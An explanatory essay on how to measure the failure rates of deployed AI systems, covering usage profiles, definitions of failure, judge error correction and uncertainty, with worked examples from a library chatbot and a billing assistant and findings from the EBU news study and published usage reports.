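# Measuring how often and when deployed AI systems fail, and what a single failure can show

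## What a claim of reliability says

Reliability is the probability that a system meets a stated requirement throughout a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for hardware, whose parts vary and wear out, and later applied it to software, which can fail even though it does not wear out. Researchers now apply it to deployed AI systems, including customer service chatbots, driverless cars, and agents (programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks). People deciding whether to depend on such a system want to know how often it will fail in their own use, which depends on that use as much as on the system.

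According to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. Without these, "99% reliable" means very little. If the operator changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can reach, tests of the old configuration may no longer apply.

A small example will carry most of the vocabulary. Suppose a public library puts a chat assistant on its website, and readers ask it about opening hours, renewals and inter-library loans (books that the library borrows from another library). Each question is a demand, one occasion on which someone asks the system to do something. A failure is an outcome that does not meet the stated requirement for the service; here the requirement is that the answer match the library's own rules, so a wrong closing time is a failure. Exposure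 is the amount of use behind a count of failures. If readers asked 4,000 questions in March and the assistant got 60 of them wrong, the exposure is 4,000 demands, and the failure rate, which is failures divided by exposure, is 1.5%. The usage profile is the mix of questions: which kinds a given group of readers asks, and how often each kind comes up. Engineers call it the operational profile. (Some failures cost more than others, and a person or a program has to judge which answers were wrong. Both complicate the count.)

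Questions are a natural unit for a service that people use now and then, but other systems need other units. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, counts demands for a plant's safety system, which acts only when something goes wrong, and operating hours for software that controls a process all day. Converting one unit into another requires further assumptions. For instance, a rate per mile gives a rate per trip only if one knows how long the trips are and whether the miles on them are equally risky.

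*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a full reliability claim for a billing-support assistant: accept this version, for these customers, only if the evidence shows with 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations about a billing dispute. The claim specifies the version, the users, the unit of use, the kind of failure and the strength of evidence, and changing any of them makes it a different claim.

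### Capability, safety and security

Capability is what a system can do. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Zhao points out that a benchmark score summarises behaviour on tasks chosen by the benchmark's compilers, whereas reliability concerns future use. The score can be evidence about reliability, but only if someone shows that the benchmark's tasks resemble those users will bring, in both kind and frequency.

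Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be highly reliable within the range of work that suits it. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their reliability score combines how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with small disturbances and how well it predicts its own mistakes. They designed the score to be independent of accuracy, so it can stay flat even when an agent becomes more accurate and therefore fails less often on the tested tasks.

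Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. In the library, an assistant that gives the wrong closing time fifty times a week is unreliable but more or less harmless. One that reveals a reader's home address to a stranger once a year may have an excellent failure rate, but the library would still be right to switch it off. Attackers choose their inputs to make the system fail, so a usage profile drawn from ordinary readers gives no estimate of what attackers will type or how often they will succeed.

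Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one dimension of reliability, defining it as harm staying bounded when failures occur, while Zhao treats safety and reliability as separate. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

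### The probability of failure on demand

For a system that handles separate demands, the basic quantity is the probability of failure on demand: the chance that the next demand, drawn at random from the usage profile, ends in a failure. Safety standards reserve the term for dangerous failures of a protective system, but the arithmetic works for any kind of failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write it as a sum over every possible demand x:

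θ = Σ Q(x) · F(x)

Q(x) is the share of all use that demand x makes up. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Multiplying them drops the demands on which the system succeeds, so θ is the share of use on which it fails.

A conventional program that fails once on some input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it, so F(x) is fixed at 0 or 1. An assessor still needs probability, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because nobody knows which possible inputs cause failures or which inputs users will send next. Language models often add a third source of uncertainty, since many services pick words partly at random and the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. F(x) then becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula for the sum stays the same.

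Nobody can list every question a reader might type, so assessors group questions into kinds and use the failure rate of each kind. For example, a student might mostly ask the library's assistant when the building closes, while a historian might mostly use it to order books from elsewhere. The figures are invented. Each kind's contribution to a person's overall failure rate is its own failure rate multiplied by its share of that person's questions.

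| Kind of question | Failure rate | Student's share | Student's contribution | Historian's share | Historian's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Renewals | 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Inter-library loans | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 60% | 12.00% |
| All questions | | 100% | 1.23% | 100% | 12.22% |

The student meets a failure about once in 81 questions and the historian about once in 8. They use the same assistant on the same day, and it treats them identically. If they compare notes, each may suspect the other of exaggerating. (Even for the student, loans make up only 5% of the questions but cause about four-fifths of the failures.)

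The gap widens over repeated use. If successive demands are independent and nothing about the system changes, the probability of getting through N demands without a failure is (1 − θ) multiplied by itself N times:

R(N) = (1 − θ)^N

Over twenty questions the student has about a 78% chance of seeing no failure. The historian has about 7%.

This applies to other software too. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1997 that users of an operating system can have dramatically different profiles, so they can experience its reliability very differently. The table understates how much two people can differ, because it gives them the same requirement and the same failure rate within each kind of question. The historian may word loan requests differently from the student, or may consider an answer a failure when the student would accept it.

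### Finding faults and estimating how often they strike

A fault is anything in a system that causes it to fail. Testers may run a system to find faults so they can be removed, or to estimate how often the system will fail in use, and the two purposes call for different tests. Frankl and colleagues call the first debug testing and the second operational testing. Zhao prefers to call the second acceptance testing, since its result is used to decide whether to accept the system, and compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly, while an examiner watches the learner drive a route chosen to resemble ordinary driving.

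In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo state that the number of tests for each class of demand should be proportional to how often that class occurs in use. A thousand test questions chosen to estimate the library assistant's failure rate for the student would therefore include 800 about opening hours, 150 about renewals and 50 about inter-library loans, although a tester looking for faults would concentrate on the strangest loan requests. If the tester instead split the questions evenly among the three kinds, the expected failure rate in the test would be about 7%, which is nearly six times the student's rate and little more than half the historian's.

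Failure rates taken from a difficult benchmark have the same problem, because its compilers chose hard tasks to expose weaknesses. Zhao places such benchmarks closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing. An assessor can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the data, which means counting each result in proportion to how common its kind of demand is in use. Reweighting can't supply missing results, so it works only if the test covered every kind of demand in the claim.

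Which kind of testing most improves a system is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious than many testers believe. Frankl and colleagues modelled the simplest case, a program with one set of failing inputs that a single fix would remove. Users hit that set with probability q on each demand, and testers hunting for faults hit it with probability d on each test. After T of these tests, the expected probability of failure is q(1 − d)^T. If testers instead draw their tests from the usage profile, d equals q and the expression becomes q(1 − q)^T. Fault-hunting therefore reduces expected failure more whenever d is larger than q, provided that each test costs the same. For example, suppose users hit the set once in 1,000 demands and fault-hunting testers hit it once in 100 tests. A hundred fault-hunting tests reduce the expected failure probability from 0.1% to about 0.037%, while a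 hundred tests drawn from ordinary use reduce it to only about 0.09%.

Fault hunting can lose its advantage when there are many sets of failing inputs, because testers may spend their effort on failures that users would almost never meet. In E. N. Adams's classic 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults were of a kind that caused trouble on average about once in 5,000 years of running.

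Zhao illustrates Adams's finding with a calculation. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years adds 1/5,000 of a failure per year, so removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 1/5, or 0.2 failures a year. That one repair lowers the failure rate ten times as much as the other hundred combined, but a team that measured progress by the number of faults removed would rank it lower. Testing that follows the usage profile avoids most of this wasted effort, because it tends to find each fault with a probability proportional to how often the fault causes a failure.

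A fault's importance depends on its severity as well as its frequency. If the 5,000-year fault would wreck a plant and the five-year fault misprints a date, the plant's owner will want the rare one fixed first. Where the remaining failures are all very rare, Frankl and colleagues concede that only a deliberate search has much chance of finding them. Such a search still cannot show how rare they are.

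Even the number of faults in a program is uncertain, because in practice people identify a fault by the change that fixed it. Frankl and colleagues observe that two teams debugging the same program may produce different lists of faults. Failures are better defined, because for a given requirement and input, the output either meets the requirement or does not.

### What one failure proves

Suppose a report proves that a system failed on one particular demand. In the formula, F(x) for that demand is then above zero, and if people ever make that demand, the probability of failure on demand is too. The size of that probability depends on how often people make the demand and on how the system handles all other demands, and the report contains neither figure.

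Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to a legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The case proves that the chatbot could give wrong advice about money, but it does not show how many other customers had asked about those fares or how many of them got a correct answer. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to sort failures by cause, but do not compute failure rates from them because the reports don't include how many times the systems were used.

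Wide use makes even very rare failures visible. If 5,000 sites run a program, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of running will appear about once a year at one of them. That site's report will look just like a report of a fault that occurs every five years. A reader who also knows how much the system has been used can conclude more, since a failure on the third question anyone ever asked suggests a high failure rate. A single failure on its own disproves the claim that such a failure cannot happen, but it is consistent with almost any claim about how often it happens.

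## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before an assessor can count failures, someone has to decide which outcomes are failures, how much use makes up one demand, and who judges the outcomes. Each decision can change the failure rate severalfold. It's best to make them before the results are in, because afterwards anyone with an interest in the rate can see which definition suits them.

In Zhao's hypothetical example, a billing-support assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing a dispute to staff, but it cannot change an account. The company accepts a version only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share of conversations with a failure of severity 3 or higher is at most 2.5%. This bound is a figure above the observed rate, calculated by a method that puts it below the true rate no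 more than 5% of the time. Testers estimate that 1.8% of conversations contain such a failure and calculate a bound of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the version. The true rate may still be under 2.5%, and a larger test might have shown that.

### Grading failures by severity

Zhao suggests that failures of severity 3 or higher might include materially incorrect advice about a bill, disclosure of private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it is not. An awkward phrase or an unresolved request need not count as heavily. Reviewers may disagree about what is "materially" incorrect. If the assistant says that a £12 late fee is £13, one reviewer may call it a serious failure and another a slip. Zhao therefore ties the grades to anchors, agreed descriptions or examples of each grade, to help independent assessors grade the same conversations the same way.

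Some assessors combine the grades into one figure. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) gives critical failures a weight of 3, high-severity failures 2, medium 1 and low 0.5, and limits the weighted total per 1,000 requests. The limit is 1 for uses such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal company tools and 100 for experiments. Different limits for different uses make sense, but the weights are harder to defend, because they make one critical failure equal to six low-severity ones. Suppose one customer service assistant discloses ten people's account details in 10,000 requests, and another writes sixty clumsy sentences in the same number. If the disclosures are graded critical and the sentences low, both assistants score 3 per 1,000, which is within the limit. Reporting a separate rate for serious failures, as Zhao does, keeps the disclosures visible.

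A system can fail even when its answer is correct. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, so an assistant that opens a stranger's account to work out the right late fee has failed. They also count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. This criterion is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a language model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer.

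The definition must also specify whether it covers the AI assistant alone or the whole service. If staff read every reply and correct the bad ones before they go out, the service fails less often than the assistant does. A company that buys the assistant and plans to use it without such staff will care about the assistant's own failure rate.

### Refusals, escalations and abandoned conversations

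A billing conversation can end when the assistant answers, when it passes the conversation to staff (an escalation), when the customer leaves, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 conversations produce 790 adequate answers, 15 answers with a serious failure, 120 escalations, 60 abandoned conversations and 15 that reach the limit. For simplicity, all the serious failures are among the answers.

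| What the assessor counts as a failure | Failures | Exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Serious failures, leaving out conversations without an answer | 15 | 805 | 1.9% |
| Serious failures and conversations that reach the limit | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| The same, plus abandoned conversations | 90 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Any ending except an adequate answer | 210 | 1,000 | 21.0% |

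The failure rate might reasonably be 1.5% to a company worried about bad advice and 21% to a customer who wanted the dispute settled without waiting for a person.

Pan and colleagues count an escalation as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and asks for human review instead of inventing a conclusion. That seems right for a difficult dispute. But an assistant that escalated every case would be useless, even though it would never give bad advice, so an assessor who counts escalations as successes needs to report how common they are.

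Abandoned conversations are harder to classify. Some customers leave because they have what they need, and others because they have lost patience. Some leave happy because the assistant wrongly told them that a refund was on its way, which is a failure of severity 3. A judge has to read these conversations, since a blanket rule would misclassify many of them.

How refusals are counted can also change which model looks better. Zhao describes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, who sorted the answers of several families of language models into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether that makes them more reliable depends partly on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

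### News answers: one study, several failure rates

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, shows how much the definition of failure matters in practice. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, and each broadcaster told the assistants to use its sources where possible. Journalists who did not know which assistant had written which answer then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. For accuracy, a "significant" issue meant errors that could materially mislead a reader.

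The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, accuracy problems in 20% and context problems in 14%, with some answers having more than one. Including minor issues raises the total to 81%. The 45% figure is more than double the share of answers with significant accuracy problems, so it should not be read as the share that got the news seriously wrong.

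The choice even changes the order of the assistants. The EBU published the counts behind its percentages, which give these rates of significant issues:

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

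Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue, mainly because the EBU counted the absence of any direct source as significant. Yet it had the lowest rate of significant issues with factual accuracy. That rate excludes errors in direct quotations, where Gemini did worst, though the overall figure of 20% includes them. In mid-2025, readers had good reason to avoid Gemini if they wanted to check sources, but not if they only wanted the basic facts.

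The EBU left refusals out of its count. This made almost no difference, since the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%. The same rule would have mattered more in an earlier BBC study, where the assistants refused 3%.

That earlier study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. The later study's overall figure of 45% isn't directly comparable, because the other broadcasters added new languages and new judges. The EBU instead compares the BBC's 51% with the 37% found in the BBC's own part of the later study.

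Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation presented a replication with similar results in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe products that have since changed. OpenAI had already replaced the model behind free ChatGPT before the EBU published them.

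### Choosing the unit of use

Zhao's limit applies to conversations. Suppose each of the 1,000 billing conversations contains six replies, and each of the 15 serious failures is a single bad reply. The failure rate is then 1.5% per conversation but 0.25% per reply, and a salesman would probably quote the lower figure.

A limit of 2.5% would be much looser if it applied to replies rather than conversations. If 2.5% of replies failed seriously and the failures were independent, about 14% of six-reply conversations would contain at least one serious failure. Real failures may well cluster, because an assistant that has misread a bill can repeat the mistake in its next reply. An assessor who needs the rate per conversation should therefore count the conversations that contain a serious failure.

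The company also needs a rule for when a conversation begins and ends. Suppose a customer gets a wrong answer on Monday, comes back on Tuesday and gets the right one. If each visit is a demand, the assistant has failed once in two demands. If the whole dispute is one demand, the company has to decide whether Tuesday's answer makes up for Monday's. Under Zhao's rule, a conversation starts with a new billing-dispute request, but the company still has to decide whether Tuesday's request is new.

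For agents, Pan and colleagues mention hours of work and tool calls (single uses of another program, such as a database search) as possible units for failure rates. Tool calls are easy to log, but the agent decides how many to make. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per job and fails at one job in ten, or once every 200 calls. If an update makes it use 40 calls per job and it still fails at one job in ten, it now fails once every 400 calls. The failure rate per call has halved, but users have just as many failed jobs.

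### When the judge is wrong

The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as checking a quoted fee against the price list) or another language model. All of them make mistakes. When failures are rare, a judge that wrongly marks even a small share of good outcomes as failures can count more false failures than real ones.

Suppose 10,000 billing conversations include 100 serious failures, a true rate of 1%. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good conversations would flag 90 failures and 297 good conversations. The measured failure rate would be 387 in 10,000, or 3.87%, and more than three-quarters of the flagged conversations would be fine. The company would therefore reject a version that was well within its limit.

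If the assessor knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the result. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches, f the share of good outcomes it wrongly flags, and r the rate it reports. The judge's flags are the failures it catches plus its false alarms:

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives r = f + p·(s − f), and therefore

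p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 0.0087 / 0.87, which is 0.01. The correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but only because the assessor knew f exactly. With the same reported rate and slightly different beliefs about f, the answer changes a lot:

| Assumed share of good outcomes wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.1% |
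| 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 4.0% | −0.2% |

At 4% the formula gives a negative failure rate, which at least makes it obvious that something is wrong. The share of failures caught matters much less here, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

To estimate f, experts have to review a sample of good conversations and see how many the judge flagged. If it wrongly flagged 6 out of 200, the estimate is 3%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 1.4% the corrected failure rate would be 2.8%, above the company's limit, and at 6.4% it would be negative. So 200 reviews are far too few to tell whether the failure rate is above the limit.

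Having experts reread everything the judge flags can be more efficient. In the example, they would read 387 conversations instead of 10,000 and, if they made no mistakes, remove all 297 false alarms. The remaining 90 failures give a rate of 0.9%, close to the true 1%. The ten failures the judge missed are much harder to find because they are among 9,613 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 300 of those would probably contain none.

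The EBU study used a similar check. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue their journalists had recorded, which would remove false alarms but do little to find problems the journalists had missed. The share of answers with a significant issue still ranged from 26% to 67% between sets of ratings. Each set covered only about 120 answers, so chance accounts for some of the spread. The EBU thinks that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed as well, along with differences in language and in the available sources, but it did not design the study to separate these causes. (The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result.)

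According to Zhao, model judges can be biased towards an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is long, or because they wrote it. Adding a second model judge may not help, since two judges with the same bias will reach the same wrong verdict. Zhao proposes having experts audit some of the verdicts and estimating the judge's errors from that sample. A judge's published accuracy on other material cannot replace this audit, because s and f depend on the requirement and the conversations being judged.

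A judge's error rates can also differ between groups of users. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of good conversations in English and 6% in Polish, a service that fails 1% of the time in both languages would appear to fail 3.87% of the time in English and 6.84% in Polish. Replacing the judge can also change the reported rate when the service hasn't changed. If a new judge wrongly flags only 1% of good English conversations, the reported English rate falls from 3.87% to 1.89%, and the operator may announce that it has halved its failures. For this reason, Zhao recommends recording the judge's version separately from the service's.

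### Complaints and thumbs-down clicks

User complaints and thumbs-down clicks already give many operators an easy source of judgments about failures. But an outcome enters this record only if the user notices something wrong and reports it, and neither happens at random. Users may miss the failures that matter most. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a dispute is settled, the customer has no reason to complain that day. If it discloses someone's account details to a stranger, the account holder isn't in the conversation to notice.

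People also miss some of the wrong answers they look at, particularly on difficult questions, as participants did in the study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao describes. Many users may not check at all. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries.

Users also complain about good outcomes. A customer who hears, correctly, that she owes the money may click thumbs-down because she dislikes the answer.

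The total number of thumbs-down clicks can be a misleading measure of how often a system fails. Suppose customers click thumbs-down after 10% of serious failures and 1% of good outcomes. In 10,000 conversations with 100 serious failures, they would click 10 times after failures and 99 times after good outcomes. Those 109 clicks amount to 1.09% of conversations, which is close to the true failure rate of 1% only by coincidence. If the failure rate doubled to 2%, the total would rise only to 118, and an operator watching the clicks would probably attribute the increase to chance.

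Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. All 36 eventually came to light, so they cannot show how many incidents are never discovered.

Complaints help find faults, since one good complaint can lead an engineer to a broken rule. But to estimate the failure rate, the operator needs to sample conversations at random and send them to the judge, whether or not anyone complained.

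## Describing how the system is used

A random sample of conversations gives the failure rate for the people using the service at the time. To estimate the rate for a particular group of users, or for next month, an assessor also needs a usage profile. The engineer John Musa described the idea for conventional software in his 1993 article *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, and researchers who assess AI systems still build on it.

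### Building the profile

The assessor divides demands into groups, estimates each group's share of use, and dates the result.

The groups should differ in difficulty, because separating requests that are equally easy adds work without changing the answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends forming them from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether the system has the evidence it needs to answer. For the billing assistant, Zhao suggests the customer's intent, language and circumstances, and what the system can retrieve. Topic alone is often too coarse. In the library, "renewals" covers ordinary renewals and requests to renew books that another reader has reserved. If the assistant handles ordinary renewals well and reserved books badly, its failure rate on renewals will change with the proportion of reserved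 books.

The features also have to be visible in the request. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that finds the official hazard statements for a chemical, and they separated chemicals with one statement from chemicals with several. Testers can do this because they have the right answers, but sorting a log of new requests this way would require looking up every answer first. The researchers suggest using a feature such as molecular size instead.

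Each extra feature multiplies the number of groups. Ten topics, ten languages and two kinds of device make 200 groups, most of them nearly empty. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, addresses a worse version of this problem in obstacle detection for trains, where weather, track, signals and people on the line all vary. He specifies how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another (it is usually warmer in summer, for example), and an algorithm works out the combinations. Ignoring these dependencies can give the wrong figure. If 10% of the library's questions are in Polish and 6% are about inter-library loans, multiplying the two gives 0.6% for loan questions in Polish, but the true figure could be 3% if Polish readers often use the assistant to order books from elsewhere.

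Logs are too long for people to read, so a classifier (usually another language model) normally sorts the demands into groups, sometimes wrongly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its classifiers against conversations that researchers had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifiers scored 0.82 for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters, but only 0.55 for what the user was trying to do. Only 35% of the conversations classified as people expressing themselves belonged in that group, so a failure rate calculated for it would mostly reflect conversations that belonged in other groups.

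A log also leaves out people who have stopped using the assistant. If it handles Polish badly, Polish readers may give up on it, which would shrink their share of the log. Zhao therefore wants a profile to list its gaps as well as its date, its uncertainty and the changes that would require an update. He proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict failures in later use.

### What large usage studies show

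The date and time of a sample matter because use changes with the hour, the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that personal matters made up about 35% of conversations with its Claude assistant on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice about sleep peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An assessor who sampled conversations in May would have had few tax questions to judge, and so would have learned little about how Claude handled them when people most needed the answers.

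Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on a seven-day sample. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of use in the March 2026 report, partly because the sampled week coincided with winter breaks in several countries. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points where students were on holiday and by 5 elsewhere. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

Use also varies by device. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. They found that health was the dominant topic on mobile devices in every hour and every month. GeekWire (2025) reported that during business hours, desktop users mostly asked work and technical questions. Microsoft's workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is used differently.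 *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that looking for information and refining existing content accounted for almost 60% of its prompts, while casual chat and entertainment made up little more than 2%. Because use differs between these products, a failure rate for "Copilot" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the product.

New features can change how people use a system. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of ChatGPT messages that involved images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, and passed 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A test set from March would under-represent these messages.

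A profile can also change because different people arrive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced trends in the use of Bing Copilot to differences between users who had started at different dates, rather than to individuals changing their habits. Individuals can change as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who had used ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. An operator can tell these two effects apart only by recording when each user joined. That date may also predict failures, since Anthropic's March report (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses.

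These studies are a poor substitute for an operator's own logs. They sort conversations by topic and purpose, which may have little to do with difficulty, and they describe very broad populations. OpenAI warns that its public dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), probably under-represents business and technical use because it leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex. Public collections of conversations can be even less representative. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined the Australian part of one such collection, WildChat, and found that self-expression made up 41% of conversations outside work, compared with 11% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. Even a long list of common tasks would miss much of what people do, because the ten most common tasks on Claude's website accounted for only 19% of its use in Anthropic's March report.

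### How much the mix matters

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed HIP-LLM, a method that combines failure rates for different kinds of task according to a usage profile. They tested it on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% in RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level.

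Someone whose work consisted of 90% BoolQ questions and 10% RACE-H questions would therefore get a right answer 87.3% of the time:

0.90 × 90.9% + 0.10 × 55.2% = 87.3%

With the proportions reversed, the figure drops to 58.8%, and the same model's failure rate more than triples, from 12.7% to 41.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, would hardly be affected.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct |
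|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

When some share of use moves from one kind of task to another, the overall failure rate changes by that share multiplied by the difference between the two tasks' failure rates. Here the share is 80 percentage points. GPT-4o's two rates differ by 35.7 points, so its overall rate changes by 28.6 points. Sonnet's differ by 6 points, so its overall rate changes by 4.8. An assessor can calculate this in advance and save effort by using a rough profile for a system that does about equally well on everything.

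The mixes are illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based the middle one on the sizes of the two test sets, and they say that such stand-ins are not suitable for real deployments. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it several times. The model's RACE-H score is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's table ranks GPT-4o last of the four models on that set, while its description of the plots ranks it second. The arithmetic is valid whichever ranking is correct, but the results are not a sound basis for choosing a model.

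### When the profile is uncertain

When a service has only short logs, or none because it has not launched, the assessor can work with a range of plausible profiles and report the resulting range of failure rates.

Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for turning a short log into a range. If m of the M demands in the log belong to a certain group, the group's expected share of future use lies between

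m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

The number s is how many imaginary demands are added to the log. The group's share is lowest if none of these demands belong to it and highest if they all do, which gives the two ends of the range. With s set to 2, a log in which 1 question out of 20 concerns inter-library loans gives a range of 4.5% to 13.6%. If 100 questions out of 2,000 concern loans, the range is 5.0% to 5.1%. This second range is too narrow, because the formula covers only the assessor's ignorance before seeing the log. Allowing for chance variation in the log would widen it to roughly 4% to 6%.

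The range is then used to calculate the failure rate. In the invented figures from earlier, the library's assistant fails on 20% of loan questions and, for the student, on about 0.24% of everything else. With the short log, the assistant's overall failure rate for the student could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. If the library's limit were 2%, more testing of the assistant would not show whether the rate was within it, but another month of logs probably would.

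In the case study by Tunctürk and colleagues, three language models read the same web page about a chemical, and the system kept each hazard statement that a majority of them reported. The team had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% chemicals with several. With this usage profile, they estimated that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. When they varied the 20% share from 5% to 35%, the range widened to about 2.9% to 6.7%. Most of this uncertainty came from their limited evidence about the models, not from varying the profile.

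That evidence was thinner than the number of tests suggests. The team submitted only nine chemicals, ten times each, to each model. When they counted chemicals instead of submissions, the range for the voting system grew to between 4.8% and 40.7%. Testing more chemicals would clearly do more good than collecting usage logs. (Voting did not clearly beat the best of the three models working alone, for which the original range was 0.05% to 3.6%.)

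### Different wordings of the same request

Even a detailed profile treats many different messages as one kind of demand. One reader types "Please could I renew my book?", another types "renew bk pls", and a third pastes in a whole reminder email. Zhao points out that a calculator that ignores spaces will give the same answer however the user spaces a sum, but a language model comes with no such guarantee. He cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning but different formatting. Recent models may be less sensitive to formatting, and the result does not show how often real users write in the formats that lower accuracy.

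The failure rate for one kind of demand is therefore itself an average over the forms in which it arrives, weighted by how common each form is. For example, the library's assistant might handle renewal requests like this:

| Form of the request | Share of renewal requests | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 80% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Abbreviations and typing errors | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
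| Pasted email | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All renewal requests | 100% | | 1.0% |

A tester who submits one neat sentence 10,000 times will get a very precise estimate of the failure rate, 0.25%, but readers will see failures four times as often. More repetitions can't correct the estimate, because people also submit pasted emails and the test doesn't include any.

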